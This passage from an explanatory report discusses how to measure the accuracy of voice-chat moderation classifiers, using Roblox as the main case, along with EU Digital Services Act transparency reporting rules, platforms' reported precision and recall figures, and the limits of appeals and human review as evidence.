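A classifier scores any sound, including speech in a language it wasn't trained on. Roblox's 2026 model covers 18 of the European Union's 24 official languages, leaving out Estonian, Irish, Latvian, Lithuanian, Maltese and Slovenian. The model's language detector has no category for Lithuanian, so it may label Lithuanian speech as Polish or Russian with some confidence, and the system would then apply the Polish or Russian threshold. To prevent this, a team can add a category for unsupported languages, trained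 on speech in many of them. It can then run the classifier on speech in that category without acting on the scores, have human moderators respond to user reports, and build a test set from the confirmed cases.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations for providers of intermediary services*, requires online services to publish a yearly report on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Small companies are exempt. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and to break the indicators down by each official EU language.

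The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets accuracy, precision and recall as the indicators. Companies must list each classifier separately, but separate rows for audio are optional. A very large platform can therefore comply without revealing how well its moderation works on speech, unless it has a classifier that handles only speech. When an item mixes languages, companies count it under the language of the infringing part. A German conversation that ends in an English insult would go into the English figures, and an item that is equally abusive in both languages would go into both.

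The regulation doesn't prescribe a false positive rate or a way of choosing test items, although companies have to explain their method. Results from two platforms, or for two languages on one platform, can therefore differ for the same reasons as the precision figures on Roblox's card. The duty to report by language also doesn't cover languages such as Arabic, Turkish and Ukrainian, which millions of people in the EU speak but which aren't official EU languages.

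Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in the common format. They cover the second half of 2025 and eight large social networks:

| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 100% | 97% | 73% |
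| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Snapchat | By country | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | By country | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | By country | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | None | 92% | 96% | 93% |

Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for every official language. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it reported by country instead. Trujillo and colleagues also list LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by country. Country is a poor substitute for language in Belgium, which has three official languages, or in Latvia, where many people speak Russian.

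YouTube's figures illustrate why accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 1.1% of the items broke the rules and the automated system missed nearly all of them, yet it classified about 98.9% of items correctly because the rest were harmless. Facebook's accuracy, rounded to 100%, is also compatible with missing almost half of all violations. None of these overall figures separates speech from text, images or the visual part of videos.

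Reported precision also depends on which removals are counted. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, lower than the 96% and 97% in the EU reports. The lower figures cover all removals worldwide, so both sets can be correct. Users can't work out from either global figure how often Meta wrongly removes Maltese posts.

Smaller services have to disclose less. Unity's *Digital Services Act* report gives a single accuracy rate of 93.10% for 856,035 automated measures, including reviews that found nothing wrong. Roblox has published the most detailed results on voice, but it isn't a very large platform and so reports under Article 15, according to Kieran Maynard, who managed the production of its report. Roblox therefore doesn't have to break accuracy down by language.

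Those results are on its model cards. The main document of Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which accompanies a separate data file, gives no accuracy figure for voice chat or for any language. It describes voice moderation as a cascade that transcribes speech and classifies the text in real time, but Roblox's engineers describe a classifier that works directly on audio and uses transcripts only to label training data. The report's description may be a simplification, or Roblox may run both systems, and anyone checking the accuracy would need to know which.

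Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the results, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the Act's most important innovations, because outsiders otherwise cannot verify what platforms disclose. KPMG (2026) reviewed the audits and found that results were steadily improving but that moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult. An auditor could test a voice classifier properly by drawing a random sample of flagged and unflagged clips in each language and having native speakers label them without seeing its scores.

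### Appeals, reviews and monitoring

Appeals can reveal false positives that a test set missed. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally since the Digital Services Act took effect. According to its EU data for 2025, Roblox fully or partly reversed 13% of 3.1 million appealed decisions. The share was 32% for removed content and 11% for suspended or terminated accounts. The Roblox figures cover all moderation, not just voice.

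A reversal rate does not measure the error rate, because only some people appeal. Outsiders also cannot easily calculate an error rate from Roblox's totals. The company received about 2.8 million appeals over account suspensions and terminations but lists only 0.6 million such penalties imposed on its own initiative. The 0.6 million excludes penalties that followed user reports, and some people may have appealed more than once.

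Appeal counts can also mislead when comparing languages, because speakers of some languages may appeal less often. Suppose a classifier wrongly penalises 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Turkish speakers, and 20% of the English speakers appeal but only 5% of the Turkish speakers do, because the form is in English. The operator would receive 200 justified appeals from English speakers and 50 from Turkish speakers, and might conclude that the classifier works better in Turkish. Short voice bans reduce appeals further, since a five-minute ban ends before most people would bother to complain. Appeals also never reveal abuse that the classifier missed.

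Users in the EU can take a dispute further, to an independent settlement body. According to the Commission, these bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, counted more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its decisions aren't binding. Roblox received only 247 such complaints in 2025, which is too few to compare 24 languages. It implemented 52% of the decisions that went against it.

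Regular human review is more representative than appeals. Every month, native speakers should label a random sample of flagged clips and another of unflagged clips in each language. With 200 flagged clips, the margin of error on a precision of 70% is about 6 points. Violations are much rarer among unflagged clips. If 1% of all clips are violations and recall is 30%, a random sample of 2,000 unflagged clips would contain only about 14 violations. Taking extra clips from just below the threshold finds more, but the team then needs to weight each clip to account for its chance of selection, as described for pre-selected training data.

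The same reviewers can explain a sudden change in the number of flags. Suppose that 1% of clips in a language are violations, and the classifier has a recall of 68% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags about 1.7% of all clips. If it starts flagging 2.5%, abuse may have more than doubled, or a software update may have changed the sound of everyone's microphone and raised the false positive rate to 1.8%. Precision would rise from 41% to about 60% in the first case and fall to 28% in the second. Reviewing a sample of 200 flagged clips is enough to tell which happened.

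User reports are another signal. According to Roblox, reports of abuse per hour of speech in the United States fell by more than half after it launched the first version of the classifier and began notifying players of violations. This is encouraging, but the before-and-after comparison had no control group and covered a mostly English-speaking market. A similar fall in Greece would not prove that the classifier works in Greek, because players also report less when they think nobody responds.

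Human reviewers can also check flags before a penalty takes effect. The time this takes depends on the false positive rate. If 1% of clips are harmful, the English threshold in the opening example would flag 1,361 of every 100,000 clips, 371 of them correctly. At 40 seconds each, checking those flags would take about 15 hours. Few services could review every flag from their voice chat, but a service could reserve review for long suspensions and for languages in which the classifier is new or has low precision.

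The reviewers need to understand what they hear. Under the Commission's regulation, very large platforms count a moderator towards a language only if the moderator has reached at least level B2 (upper intermediate) in it. A reviewer at that level can follow a normal conversation but may not recognise regional slang, a reclaimed slur or a threat disguised as a joke. They might then approve the classifier's mistakes, which would make the measured precision higher than the true precision. A team can check for this by having native speakers from several regions review some of the same clips.
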